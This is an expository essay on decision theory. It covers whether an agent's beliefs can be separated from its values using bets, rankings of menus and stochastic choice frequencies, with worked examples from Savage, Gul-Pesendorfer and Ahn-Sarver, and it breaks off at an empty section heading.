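# Separating an agent's beliefs from its values using menu choice and stochastic choice

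## Why one pattern of choice fits many pairs of beliefs and values

Decision theory explains a choice under uncertainty by how likely the agent thinks each possible state of the world is and how much it values what it would get in each. Theorists represent the first as a probability and the second as a utility. An observer sees only the choices. Around 1930, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by the bets that person would accept, and much of decision theory has since tried to infer beliefs and values from choices in the same way. Economists call the strict form of this programme revealed preference. Under it, a psychological quantity belongs in the theory only if it corresponds to some pattern of observable choice.

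Someone who pays a high premium for flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it. This is an example of the belief-value confound, in which the same choices fit both a likely state with low stakes and an unlikely state with high stakes. There are several partial answers to which data could resolve the confound, and they all start from a short piece of algebra.

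### Acts, lotteries and menus

An act is an option whose outcome depends on which state of the world is true. Betting on rain is an act, and so is leaving the umbrella at home. Rain is an objective state, a fact that the observer can describe and later check. Some models also use subjective states, which are the agent's possible future tastes. The observer never sees these and infers them from the agent's choices. A lottery is an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities, like a spin of a fair roulette wheel, so the agent doesn't have to judge how likely each outcome is. A menu is a set of options from which the agent will choose later.

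The classical data are a complete ranking of acts, so we know which of any two the agent would take. Stochastic choice data instead show how often the agent (or a population of agents) picks each option from each menu.

Expected utility is the standard rule that ties choices to beliefs and values. An agent that follows it ranks acts by

V(f) = Σₛ μ(s) U(s, f(s)).

Here f is the act, f(s) is its outcome in state s, μ(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and U(s, x) is the utility of outcome x when s is the true state. U depends on s to allow for state-dependent utility, which means that the same outcome can be worth different amounts in different states. For example, a thousand dollars may be worth more or less to someone when they are healthy than when they are sick.

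A quantity is identified if every version of the model that fits the data gives it the same value. A model may fit and predict perfectly while its parts remain unidentified, because some other combination of parts fits just as well.

### The rescaling

Suppose that μ gives every state some positive probability, and take any other belief μ′ that does so too. Now define a new utility function by

U′(s, x) = U(s, x) · μ(s)/μ′(s).

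For every act f,

Σₛ μ′(s) U′(s, f(s)) = Σₛ μ(s) U(s, f(s)),

because the two μ′(s) cancel in each term. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets the argument out in this form and draws the consequence: an observer with the agent's complete ranking of acts still cannot tell μ from μ′. The two pairs agree on more than the ranking, since they give each act the same number. Any rule that picks from a menu by these numbers alone, whether exactly or with random error, therefore produces the same choices under both.

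Two gamblers, Ann and Bea, bet on tomorrow's weather. Ann thinks rain is 50% likely and values a dollar at 1 whether it rains or not. Bea thinks rain is only 25% likely, but she values a dollar at 3 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. A ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to Ann and 0.25 × 3 × 10 = 7.5 to Bea. A ticket that pays 10 dollars if it stays dry is also worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to Ann and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 to Bea, so both are indifferent between the tickets. Four dollars for certain is worth 4 to Ann and 6 to Bea, so both prefer either ticket. Bea's value for any bet is 1.5 times Ann's, and multiplying all values by the same factor doesn't change any choice. Dividing Bea's utilities by 1.5 gives 2 and 2/3, which match the formula for U′. A third gambler who is 90% sure of rain, and who values a dollar one ninth as much if it rains as if it stays dry, would also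 bet like Ann.

Tsakas gives the example of a paralysed man who may or may not recover. His wife, who is risk-neutral, is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may well value money more if he recovers, because she could spend it with him. If she values it nine times as much in that case, the same indifference implies a 50% chance, and if she values it 81 times as much, a 10% chance.

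Choices among acts determine the product μ(s)U(s, ·), up to one positive factor common to all states and a constant added within each. They also show that the agent gives a probability above zero to any state in which it cares what it receives. But an agent can think a state probable and still not care what it receives there. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) gives the example of an expert on a foreign election who believes that a certain candidate will win, but regards his victory as such a disaster that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She will bet nothing on his victory, so an observer who goes by her bets will conclude that she thinks it impossible.

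### How Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann, obtain one probability

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) nevertheless contains a theorem that derives a single probability measure from choices among acts. Two of his postulates, P3 and P4, concern the confound. P3 requires that if the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y, it also prefers x to y conditional on any event that matters to its choices. P4 requires that if the agent would rather bet on one event than another, it would do so whatever the prize. If the agent's preferences satisfy these and his other postulates, they can be represented by a utility function u(x) that is the same in every state, together with exactly one probability measure.

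Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a similar result in 1963 by an easier method. In their framework, the state determines which lottery the agent gets to play, so the outcomes themselves include known probabilities. The usual rationality conditions for lotteries then yield a separate value function for each state. One further axiom, that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state, implies that the function for state s equals a(s)u(x) + b(s), where u is the same in every state and a(s) is positive for every state that matters. When scaled to sum to one, the weights a(s) have the form of a probability distribution.

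That last step goes beyond the data, because a weight a(s) could equally be the agent's belief in s or that belief multiplied by how much outcomes matter to the agent in s. Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann, resolve this by choosing the representation with the same utility function in every state, and the probability is unique only relative to that choice.

Part of state-independence is testable, so it is easy to mistake the whole of it for an empirical finding. Baccelli separates the testable part from the rest with variations on a story that goes back to the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer wants to infer his opinion of her chances from his bets. Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, and values x dollars at x if she lives.

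Suppose first that her death would make him cautious, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him. Offer him a prize either if she dies or if some event occurs that has a probability of one in ten and can happen only if she survives. With a prize of 100 dollars, he bets on the one-in-ten event (0.1 × 100 = 10 against 0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of 9 dollars, he bets on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5 against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). His preferred bet changes with the size of the prize, which violates P4, so the observer can see that something is wrong.

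Suppose instead that her death would leave him downhearted. He would go on as before but enjoy everything half as much, so x dollars would be worth x/2 to him. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Savage's method then assigns a probability of two thirds to her survival, although Mr Smith thinks it an even chance, and no bet he could make would reveal the error.

Tsakas therefore distinguishes state-independent preferences, which the axioms express and choices can refute, from state-independent utilities, which are an extra assumption about how to interpret preferences that satisfy the axioms. Edi Karni, a decision theorist who has worked on the problem for decades, calls this assumption a convention. Savage acknowledged in his reply to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

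### What counts as a constant outcome

The beliefs we infer from Ann's bets depend on the convention that a dollar has the same value whether or not it rains. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed the problem in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli (2019) restates in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* and which is adapted here to the weather. Suppose a franc buys one dollar if it rains tomorrow and three dollars if it stays dry. If we assume that a dollar has the same value in both states, Ann's bets imply that she thinks rain and no rain equally likely. When the same bets are converted to francs, she needs three francs on rain to match one franc on dry weather. If we instead assume that a franc has constant value, her bets imply that she thinks rain 25% likely.

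Ann's supposed belief differs between the two calculations only because the observer changed the unit in which an outcome counts as "the same". *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's uniqueness result implicitly assumes that acts with a constant outcome also have constant utility. But which outcomes have constant utility depends on the agent's values, which are part of what the observer set out to learn.

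Savage answered Aumann by describing outcomes more fully, so that 50 dollars with his wife alive and 50 dollars with his wife dead are different outcomes for Mr Smith. But Savage's theorem requires every outcome to be available in every state, as Baccelli points out, so the agent would have to rank acts such as one that delivers "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" even in the state where the operation fails. Ramsey's device doesn't solve the problem either. He looked for an "ethically neutral" event, one whose occurrence the agent does not care about in itself, and used it to calibrate the probability one half. If the only evidence of neutrality is indifference between bets on the event and bets against it, rain would wrongly count as neutral for Bea.

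### Could any choice settle it?

Baccelli argued in 2015 that when an agent cannot influence which state occurs, choices alone cannot fully separate its beliefs from its values. This follows immediately for people like Mr Smith, since the rival pairs of beliefs and values yield identical choices. Even the assumption of state-independent utility goes beyond choice, because it means that Mr Smith, considering only what the money is worth, is indifferent between "50 dollars and she lives" and "50 dollars and she dies", and nobody can ever offer him that pair of options. The remedy that Baccelli examines, due to Karni and David Schmeidler, requires agents to state exactly such hypothetical rankings.

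The argument is weaker for utilities whose dependence on events shows up in choices. Baccelli imagines an agent whose utility for money is x in one event, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth, and conjectures that no method confined to Savage's data could recover its beliefs. The example is contrived, and the algebra already covers ordinary agents.

Baccelli's later paper limits the claim to expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, goes further and calls the failure of identification a "knife-edge case" that disappears once agents depart from that rule in the right way. For example, someone extremely averse to uncertainty might judge an insurance contract by its worst case over all possible probabilities of injury. They will buy cover until their utility when injured equals their utility when healthy, so an observer can infer from the purchase where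 the two utilities are equal. Under expected utility the observer can't infer this, because a low utility in one state can always be offset by a high probability of that state. However, Baccelli has to assume further that state-dependence does not vary with the act, and notes that the sets of probabilities in these models appear to mix what agents believe with how much they dislike uncertainty.

Some theorists deny that this is a problem. On a view that Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, attributes to earlier decision theory, state-independent utility is merely a normalisation, like the choice of a zero point for temperature. The resulting probability is the one the model needs, and it predicts the agent's choices among acts equally well even if it differs from some "actual" belief in the agent's head. "Belief" need mean nothing more than this normalised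 probability. The claim about prediction is correct for choices among the original acts, and Baccelli concedes it too, except in some dynamic strategic settings. The view fails when somebody wants the belief for another purpose. Mrs Smith may want her husband's opinion because he is a surgeon. An investor who consults a property expert wants to know where the expert thinks prices will go, not whether the expert will buy a house.

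### Where the two pairs come apart

New information does not always show which pair of beliefs and values an agent has. Suppose Ann and Bea both see a bank of cloud that appears before 80% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. Ann's probability of rain rises to two thirds and Bea's to 40%. Ann now weights a rainy dollar against a dry one at 2 to 1. Bea does too, because she values a dollar three times as much in rain (0.4 × 3 against 0.6 × 1). Bayesian updating multiplies each state's term by the same likelihood in both models, so the two models still imply the same choices.

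Suppose instead that Ann and Bea both adopt a trusted forecaster's announced 50% chance of rain. Ann goes on betting as before. Bea now gives a dollar she receives if it rains three times the weight of one she receives if it stays dry, so she buys rain tickets. The cloud changed their beliefs by a known ratio, but the announcement replaced their beliefs with a known number, so Bea's next bets depend only on her values. An observer who had fitted Ann's parameters to Bea's bets would have predicted no change. One possible remedy is to collect richer data of this kind, in which something other than the agent's own belief supplies the probabilities.

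Judgements of welfare depend on which beliefs and values lie behind a choice, even when the choice itself is the same. If the true chance of rain is 50%, Ann is right to be indifferent between the two 10-dollar tickets, but Bea is making a mistake given her own values, because at the true odds the rain ticket is worth 15 to her and the dry ticket 5. Telling her the odds would help her but not Ann. Mononen gives a policy example of the same problem. A government that wants more people to wear seat belts can pay for an information campaign or for a more comfortable belt. The campaign helps if people leave their belts off because they think that only reckless drivers crash, and the redesign helps if they know the risk and dislike the strap.

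## Ranking menus, or choosing from them: what each kind of data leaves open

Anyone can check whether it rained, so an observer of Ann and Bea at least knows which states their beliefs are about. But agents are often unsure of their own future tastes, which nobody else can see. Each possible taste is a subjective state. Suppose Clara is booking a restaurant for a dinner several months away. With probability 3/4 she will want steak, and will value it at 1 more than salad. With probability 1/4 she will want salad, and will value it at 3 more than steak.

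An observer could record how Clara ranks menus when she books, or how often she orders each dish over many such dinners. From her ranking, the observer can infer only the product of each taste's probability and its strength (how much her utilities differ when she has that taste). Her orders reveal the probabilities but not the strengths.

### Preference for flexibility

David Kreps showed in 1979 how a ranking of menus can reveal uncertainty about future tastes. If Clara knew whether she would want steak or salad, she would rank each menu by its best dish, so a menu with both would be no better than one with only her favourite. If she strictly prefers the menu {steak, salad} to {steak} and to {salad}, she must think that she might want either. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini compare how Kreps infers states from a preference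 for flexibility to how Savage infers probabilities from bets.

Kreps assumed that adding dishes to a menu never makes it worse. Under this and other mild conditions, the agent ranks menus as if by

V(A) = Σₛ max{U(b, s) : b in A}.

Here A is a menu, b is a dish on it, and U(b, s) is the utility of that dish in subjective state s. The agent expects to learn s before ordering and then to take the best dish. The formula contains no probabilities because the utilities can absorb them. Kreps found that the addition has no behavioural content either, since we can represent exactly the same rankings with any other strictly increasing function of the best utilities.

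The states aren't unique either. Dekel and colleagues imagine an agent with three possible dishes, say soup, salad and steak, who ranks menus only by length, preferring longer ones. One explanation is that there are three states, and in each of them a different dish is worth 2 and the others are worth 1. Menus of one, two and three dishes then have values of 4, 5 and 6. Another is that the utilities of soup, salad and steak are 1, 2 and 3 in one state, 2, 3 and 1 in another, and 3, 1 and 2 in the third. The menus then have values of 6, 8 and 9, which gives the same ranking. The two explanations have no taste in common, since the agent is indifferent between two of the dishes in every state of the first and never indifferent in the second. An observer who can't tell what the possible tastes are can't learn how likely each one is.

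Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. For example, one menu might offer soup or a coin flip between salad and steak, and a longer menu might add a coin flip between soup and salad. If each state has a single favourite dish and the others tie, the new option is never better than the best old one, so the agent gains nothing from it. But if in some possible state the agent values soup at 2, salad at 3 and steak at 1, the new coin flip is worth 2.5 in that state and the old options are worth 2 each, so the agent would strictly prefer the longer menu.

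### The menu ranking fixes a product

In the model of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, the value of a menu of lotteries is

V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) · max{Uₛ(p) : p in A}.

Here μ(s) is the probability of state s, and Uₛ is an expected-utility function, so the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Each state has positive probability, no two states have the same ranking of lotteries, and no state leaves the agent indifferent among all lotteries.

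The supplement to *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver 2013) lists axioms that are equivalent to this formula when there are finitely many states. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, some menu must be strictly better than another, and adding options must never make a menu worse. The central axiom is independence, which requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers αA + (1−α)C to αB + (1−α)C. Here αA + (1−α)C is the menu of all lotteries that yield some p from A with probability α and some q from C otherwise. A final axiom keeps the number of states finite by requiring that, for some fixed number N, every menu has a subset of at most N options that is as good as the whole menu.

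For most of their analysis, Dekel and colleagues drop the requirement that adding options never makes a menu worse, because someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant without steak. Their original continuity axiom was too weak to guarantee the additive formula, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues published a stronger one in a 2007 corrigendum.

Lotteries make the set of possible tastes unique, but not the probabilities. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, state exactly how much freedom remains. Suppose μ and U represent an agent's ranking of menus. Then μ′ and U′ represent the same ranking if and only if, once we match up the states,

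U′ₛ = a(s)Uₛ + b(s) and μ′(s) = c · μ(s)/a(s),

where a(s) is any positive number for each state, b(s) is any number, and c is whatever constant makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is the rescaling that made Ann and Bea indistinguishable, with tastes in place of weather, so the ranking again fixes only the product of probability and utility.

Clara's ranking of menus does not separate her beliefs from her values. If a restaurant serves only steak, adding salad is worth 3 to her with probability 1/4, or 0.75 in expectation. If it serves only salad, adding steak is worth 1 with probability 3/4, which is also 0.75. Dan thinks he is equally likely to want steak or salad and will value whichever he wants at 1.5 more than the other. Adding either dish to a menu with only the other is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to him too.

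Clara and Dan also agree about every menu of lotteries over the two dishes. Describe each lottery by its probability of steak, and set the value of the less wanted dish at zero in each state. Someone who wants steak will pick the lottery with the highest probability of steak on the menu, and someone who wants salad will pick the one with the lowest. If we call these probabilities h and l, the menu is worth

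¾ · 1 · h + ¼ · 3 · (1 − l) = 0.75(1 + h − l)

to Clara, and ½ · 1.5 · h + ½ · 1.5 · (1 − l), which is the same number, to Dan. More extreme diners fit as well. Someone who sees only a 1% chance of wanting salad, but would then value it at 75 more than steak, ranks all these menus as Clara does, provided that her gap when she wants steak is about 0.76.

Ahn and Sarver's supplement contains a theorem that derives a unique probability measure from a ranking of menus, but this measure may not match the agent's beliefs. The theorem rescales the utility function in every state to the same size, which moves differences in strength into the weights. For Clara, the weights on wanting steak and wanting salad are proportional to ¾ × 1 and ¼ × 3, so the measure gives each taste a probability of one half. Dan gets the same measure, which happens to match his beliefs but not Clara's. Savage's method likewise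 misidentified Mr Smith's beliefs about his wife's chances.

A ranking of menus also reflects only the tastes that the agent anticipates. If Clara turns out to order steak every time, her ranking of menus is just as consistent, but she was wrong to expect that she might want salad. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the agent actually foresees a list of future tastes or merely chooses as if it did.

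### Choice frequencies fix the probabilities

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer start from what people order. Write λ(p, A) for the frequency with which an agent picks lottery p from menu A. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), *Random Expected Utility*, nature draws a utility function at random before each choice, and the agent then picks whatever maximises it. Leaving ties aside,

λ(p, A) = the total probability μ(s) of the states s in which p maximises Uₛ on A.

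The agent makes no mistakes in this model. Its choices vary only because its tastes do. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that some random expected utility generates a set of choice frequencies if and only if the frequencies satisfy four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if p is in A and B contains A, then λ(p, B) ≤ λ(p, A). Adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more popular.
- Linearity: λ(αp + (1−α)q, αA + (1−α){q}) = λ(p, A). Suppose a waiter will toss a coin and, if it lands heads, bring soup whatever the diner ordered. The diner should still order steak as often as before.
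- Extremeness: the agent picks only extreme points of A, which are lotteries that are not mixtures of other lotteries on the menu. Someone who could have steak or salad never picks a coin flip between them.
- Mixture continuity: the frequencies of choice from αA + (1−α)B change continuously with α, so a small change in how we mix two menus never makes the frequencies jump.

None of the four axioms is redundant. The supplement to *Random Expected Utility* gives examples that each violate one axiom and satisfy the other three. In one, restated in terms of dishes, a diner always orders salad from a menu of steak and salad, but orders steak half the time when the menu also lists a coin flip between the two. This violates only monotonicity. In another, the diner orders salad half the time from the longer menu, and steak and the coin flip a quarter of the time each, which violates only extremeness.

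Theorists already had conditions for deciding whether choice frequencies could come from random utility, including coherency, which Clark proposed in 1995. Coherency requires that whenever a weighted sum of "p is best in A" indicators is non-negative for every possible utility function, the same weighted sum of the observed frequencies is also non-negative. It applies even if an observer has data from only some menus, but Gul and Pesendorfer argue that it has no clear behavioural meaning and that an experiment to test it would be hard to design. Their own axioms are easier to test, and most experiments on expected utility have in effect tested one of them, linearity.

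Ties need separate treatment. A diner who values soup, salad and steak at 1, 2 and 3 is indifferent between salad and a coin flip between soup and steak, so the utility function doesn't determine what she orders. Gul and Pesendorfer have the agent draw a second utility function to choose among the options that tie under the one it drew at the start. If τₛ(p, A) is the probability that p is among the best options in state s and survives this tie-break, then

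λ(p, A) = Σₛ μ(s) τₛ(p, A).

Whatever tie-breaking rule the agent uses, its choices still satisfy the four axioms.

Suppose that two versions of the model fit the same frequencies. To show that their probabilities must agree, Ahn and Sarver list every taste that appears in either version and construct a menu on which each taste has a different favourite. They start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance. For each taste, they move a small, fixed distance away from that lottery, raising the chance of outcomes with above-average utility and lowering the chance of the others, in proportion to how far each utility is from the average. For that taste, the resulting lottery is strictly better than any other within the same distance, so it is the taste's favourite on the menu made up of these lotteries. The frequency with which the agent picks it must equal the taste's probability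 in both versions, so the versions agree. For Clara, the ordinary menu of steak and salad is enough. She orders steak 75% of the time and salad 25%, and these are the probabilities of her two tastes.

The strength of each taste remains unknown for the same reason. Multiplying Uₛ by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which option is best in state s, so an observer can rescale the utilities in each state separately without changing any choice frequency. Gul and Pesendorfer's uniqueness theorem is about the probabilities of tastes, not their strength, because each set of utility functions to which they assign a probability contains all positive multiples of its members.

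Emil, for example, wants steak with probability 3/4 and salad with probability 1/4, like Clara, but he values the dish he wants at only 1 more than the other. From every menu of lotteries over the two dishes, he and Clara choose each lottery with the same probability.

| | Chance of wanting steak / salad | Gap in value when wanting steak / salad | Value of adding steak / salad to the other | Share of orders, steak / salad |
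|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 3/4, 1/4 | 1, 3 | 0.75, 0.75 | 75%, 25% |
| Dan | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 50%, 50% |
| Emil | 3/4, 1/4 | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 75%, 25% |

The difference between Clara and Emil matters to a restaurant that has to drop one of the dishes. Emil would lose three times as much if it dropped steak as if it dropped the other dish, while Clara would lose the same amount either way. A manager who looked only at their orders would probably keep the steak for both of them. As Ahn and Sarver point out, we can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether replacing one sometimes-chosen option with another raises or lowers an agent's expected utility.

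Calling μ a belief requires a further assumption, because the frequencies show how often each taste occurs, not how often anyone expected it to. In data from a population, 75% steak and 25% salad could mean that three quarters of the diners always want steak and the rest always want salad, with no one uncertain about anything. A single diner who chose with the same frequencies may have been sure each time that she would want steak. Ahn and Sarver combine the frequencies with a ranking of menus partly to test whether agents anticipate their tastes correctly. Even the claim that tastes vary depends on the model, since a diner who always prefers steak but sometimes errs, as under Boltzmann choice, could also order steak 75% of the time.

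### Why the options have to be lotteries

If the menus contain only plain dishes, choice frequencies don't generally fix the probabilities either. They do with up to three options, but Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that they may not with four. Suppose everyone prefers both steak and salad to soup or bread. Half of the diners prefer steak to salad, and half prefer soup to bread. Those who prefer soup could be the same people who prefer steak, or they could be the people who prefer salad. In both cases, diners split evenly between steak and salad when the menu has both, and if it has only one of them, everyone takes that one. They split evenly between soup and bread when those are the only options. Choice frequencies can't distinguish the two cases because nobody's choice from a single menu shows both preferences.

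With lotteries, an observer can ask about the main dish and the side together. Suppose each diner chooses steak or salad to receive if a coin lands heads, and soup or bread to receive if it lands tails. An expected-utility maximiser picks her preferred dish for each outcome. If the steak lovers prefer soup, half of the diners will choose steak with soup and half will choose salad with bread. If the steak lovers prefer bread, the diners will instead choose steak with bread or salad with soup. This works because expected utility is linear, so what a diner prefers on heads doesn't depend on what she would get on tails.

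An observer without lotteries could instead rule out some rankings in advance. For instance, if the observer knew that no steak lover prefers bread to soup, the four-dish problem would disappear. But Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that as the number of options grows, the fraction of all possible rankings that an identified random utility model can allow quickly approaches zero, so with many options the observer would have to rule out almost all of them.

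Lotteries help only if the agents maximise expected utility, and many people don't. The best-known evidence is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries that many people make and that no expected-utility function can explain. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin 2020) shows that the four-dish problem can then return even though the menus contain lotteries. Lin uses three prizes with utilities u of 0, ½ and 1, and a rule known as weighted utility, under which a lottery with probabilities pᵢ has the value

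V(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ uᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ.

The weights gᵢ let people count a prize for more or less than its probability. If the weights are all equal, people maximize ordinary expected utility. In Lin's example, the best and worst prizes have a weight of 1. Half the population gives the middle prize a weight of ½, and the other half gives it 2. Both groups prefer a lottery to the middle prize exactly when it gives a higher chance of the best prize than of the worst, but they differ in how they rank the lotteries above the middle prize and in how they rank those below it.

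We can create a new population by exchanging the lower parts of the rankings. People keep their own ranking of lotteries at least as good as the middle prize, but adopt the other group's ranking of the rest. None of the choice frequencies change, because everyone chooses from the upper part of their ranking if a menu has anything at least as good as the middle prize, and from the lower part otherwise. The upper part corresponds to steak and salad, and the lower part to soup and bread. The coin flip no longer reveals how the two parts go together, because without linearity a person's choice of a combination need not match the choices they would make from each menu separately. Everyone in both populations still likes a lottery better when probability moves from a worse prize to a better one, so the example doesn't depend on bizarre tastes.

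In a second example from Lin, choice frequencies satisfy all of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. With three prizes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle and a person's preferences as lines of equally good lotteries. The lines are parallel under expected utility, but under weighted utility they fan out from a point outside the triangle. Lin draws that point uniformly at random from a circle around the triangle, and makes preference equally likely to increase clockwise or anticlockwise around it. Given three lotteries p, q and r that form a triangle with an angle of α degrees at p, the population picks p with probability ½(1 − α/180). A population of expected-utility maximisers whose direction of preference is uniformly random would choose with the same probabilities. The data can therefore pass every test of random expected utility, and yield a distribution of tastes that is unique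 among those the model allows, even though nobody in the population maximises expected utility.

Uniqueness returns under some narrower assumptions. Lin recovers it for weighted utility with three prizes by assuming that everyone ranks the prizes in the same order and likes a lottery better when probability shifts toward higher-ranked prizes. This is reasonable when the prizes are amounts of money, but less so when they are goods like steak and salad, which people may rank differently. Without this assumption, an observer can still recover the distribution from data on how the same person chooses from several menus, which show how often someone who picks p from one menu also picks q from another. For weighted utility with three prizes, these joint frequencies are enough if they cover three menus of two options each.

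## The two kinds of data together: the Ahn–Sarver model

An observer who sees only Clara's ranking of menus can't tell her from Dan, and one who sees only her orders can't tell her from Emil. An observer who records both can tell all three apart. Ahn and Sarver built a model on this idea. The ranking fixes the product of each taste's probability and its strength, and the orders fix the probability, so dividing the product by the probability should give the strength.

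The division works only if both numbers involve the same probability, which they don't if Clara misjudged how likely each taste was. Her ranking reflects the probabilities she had in mind when she booked, while her orders reflect how often each taste occurred at the table.

### Two periods and two observations

In period 1 of the model, the agent chooses a menu of lotteries. In period 2, she picks a lottery from that menu according to her taste at the time, which she may not have known in advance. The observer has her complete ranking of finite menus of lotteries from period 1 and a random choice rule λ from period 2, which gives the probability that she picks each lottery from every menu. These include menus she would never have chosen, so an experimenter would sometimes have to assign her a menu she didn't want.

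Each kind of data on its own fits one of the models in the previous section. The observer obtains a list of anticipated tastes from the ranking, with probabilities μ₁(s) and utility functions U₁ₛ. She obtains a list of actual tastes from the choice frequencies, with probabilities μ₂(s), utility functions U₂ₛ and a tie-breaking rule. Nothing so far requires the two lists to agree. For example, a diner could book a table as if she might want steak or salad, then order as if she might want steak or soup.

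A joint representation uses the same list S of tastes for both periods. Each taste s in S has one probability μ(s), one expected-utility function Uₛ and one tie-breaking rule τₛ. Together, these must reproduce both the agent's ranking of menus and how often she chooses each option from a menu. An agent who literally fits this description knows in period 1 how often she will have each taste and how much each option will then be worth to her.

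### The two axioms

Ahn and Sarver link the two periods with two axioms. Axiom 1 requires that an option worth adding is sometimes chosen:

if A ∪ {p} is strictly better than A, then λ(p, A ∪ {p}) > 0.

Clara prefers a restaurant with steak and salad to one with only steak, so the axiom implies that she sometimes orders salad there. The axiom rules out people who enjoy having options they never use.

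The two component models already imply that adding options never makes a menu worse and never makes an existing option more popular. Given these two conditions, Axiom 1 is equivalent to consequentialism, the principle that an agent is indifferent between menus A and B if she would choose from them with the same frequencies. To see why Axiom 1 implies consequentialism, we can delete from A every option she never picks, then put the deleted options back one at a time. She never picks them at any stage, so by Axiom 1 none of them improves the menu, and by the first condition none of them makes it worse. A is therefore exactly as good as the set of options she picks from it. The same is true of B, and she picks the same options from both menus, so she is indifferent between them.

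The converse of Axiom 1 would require that any option she sometimes chooses is worth adding. This is too strong because of ties. If a menu lists the same steak twice, a diner who wants steak may toss a coin between the two entries. She then sometimes picks the second entry, but would lose nothing if the restaurant deleted it.

Axiom 2 excludes such cases by changing the options slightly. Suppose p is not on menu A, and suppose that for some ε > 0,

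λ(q, B ∪ {q}) > 0 for every lottery q within ε of p and every menu B within ε of A.

Then A ∪ {p} must be strictly better than A. Two menus are within ε of each other if every option on each menu is less than ε away from some option on the other. Suppose we replace the duplicate steak on the menu of steak and salad with a lottery that yields steak 99% of the time and salad 1% of the time. A diner who wants steak now prefers the original steak, and one who wants salad prefers the salad, so nobody picks the lottery. The duplicate therefore fails the condition, and Axiom 2 doesn't require it to improve the menu. If we instead add salad to a menu with only steak, Clara still chooses the salad when she wants it, even after small changes to either dish. Axiom 2 therefore requires the salad to improve the menu, as it does for her.

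### From the axioms to one list of tastes

Ahn and Sarver prove that when the ranking and the frequencies each fit their own model, a joint representation exists if and only if the pair satisfies Axioms 1 and 2. In their proof, they first match the two lists of tastes and then adjust the utilities.

To match anticipated tastes with actual ones, Ahn and Sarver use the menu from the proof that choice frequencies determine the probabilities of tastes. It contains a favourite lottery for every taste on either list, and two tastes share a favourite only if they rank all lotteries the same way. Take an anticipated taste whose favourite is p. Removing p would leave the agent worse off if she turned out to have that taste, so she strictly prefers the menu with p to the menu without it. By Axiom 1, she must sometimes pick p. Some actual taste therefore has p as its favourite, and it must rank lotteries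 exactly as the anticipated taste does.

Axiom 2 matches each actual taste to an anticipated one. Suppose an actual taste has p as its favourite. Since p is strictly better for that taste than everything else on the menu, she would still sometimes choose it after any small enough change to p or to the other options. Axiom 2 then implies that including p makes the menu strictly better, so some anticipated taste has p as its favourite. Neither list contains the same taste twice, so the actual and anticipated tastes match one to one.

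The paired tastes agree on how to rank lotteries, but their probabilities may differ. To remove the difference, Ahn and Sarver keep the probabilities μ₂ and the tie-breaking rule from the choice frequencies, and define new utilities by

Uₛ(p) = (μ₁(s)/μ₂(s)) · U₁ₛ(p).

Then μ₂(s)Uₛ = μ₁(s)U₁ₛ in every state, so every menu keeps its value. The choice frequencies also stay the same, since they don't depend on the scale of the utilities in each state. The same rescaling made Bea indistinguishable from Ann. Here it moves any difference between the two lists' probabilities into the utilities.

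Their uniqueness theorem concerns how much freedom remains. Two joint representations fit the same data if and only if, once we match up their tastes, they have the same probabilities, their tie-breaking rules produce the same choices, and

U′ₛ = αUₛ + β(s)

for a single positive number α. The ranking of menus alone allowed a different factor a(s) for each state, provided that the probabilities changed to μ′(s) = c · μ(s)/a(s). The choice frequencies now force μ′(s) = μ(s), so a(s) must equal c in every state. The constants β(s) can still vary, but they don't affect how much better one option is than another within a state.

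Clara is indifferent between a restaurant with only steak and one with only salad, so the observer learns that her two products of probability and gap are equal. Her orders show that she wants steak with probability 3/4 and salad with probability 1/4. Dividing the equal products by these probabilities gives gaps in the ratio 1 to 3, so salad matters three times as much to her when she wants salad as steak does when she wants steak. Dan has the same products but orders each dish half the time, so his two gaps are equal. Emil thinks a menu with only steak is as good as a menu with salad and a lottery that yields steak with probability 2/3 and salad otherwise (0.75 against 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3). His product for salad is therefore one third of his product for steak. Dividing these by his probabilities, 1/4 for salad and 3/4 for steak, gives equal gaps.

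With both kinds of data, the manager who had to drop a dish can tell Clara from Emil. He can also compare how much Clara loses on different evenings, which he couldn't do with either kind of data alone. Taking salad away on a night when she wants it hurts her three times as much as taking steak away on a night when she wants steak.

### A diner who misjudges herself

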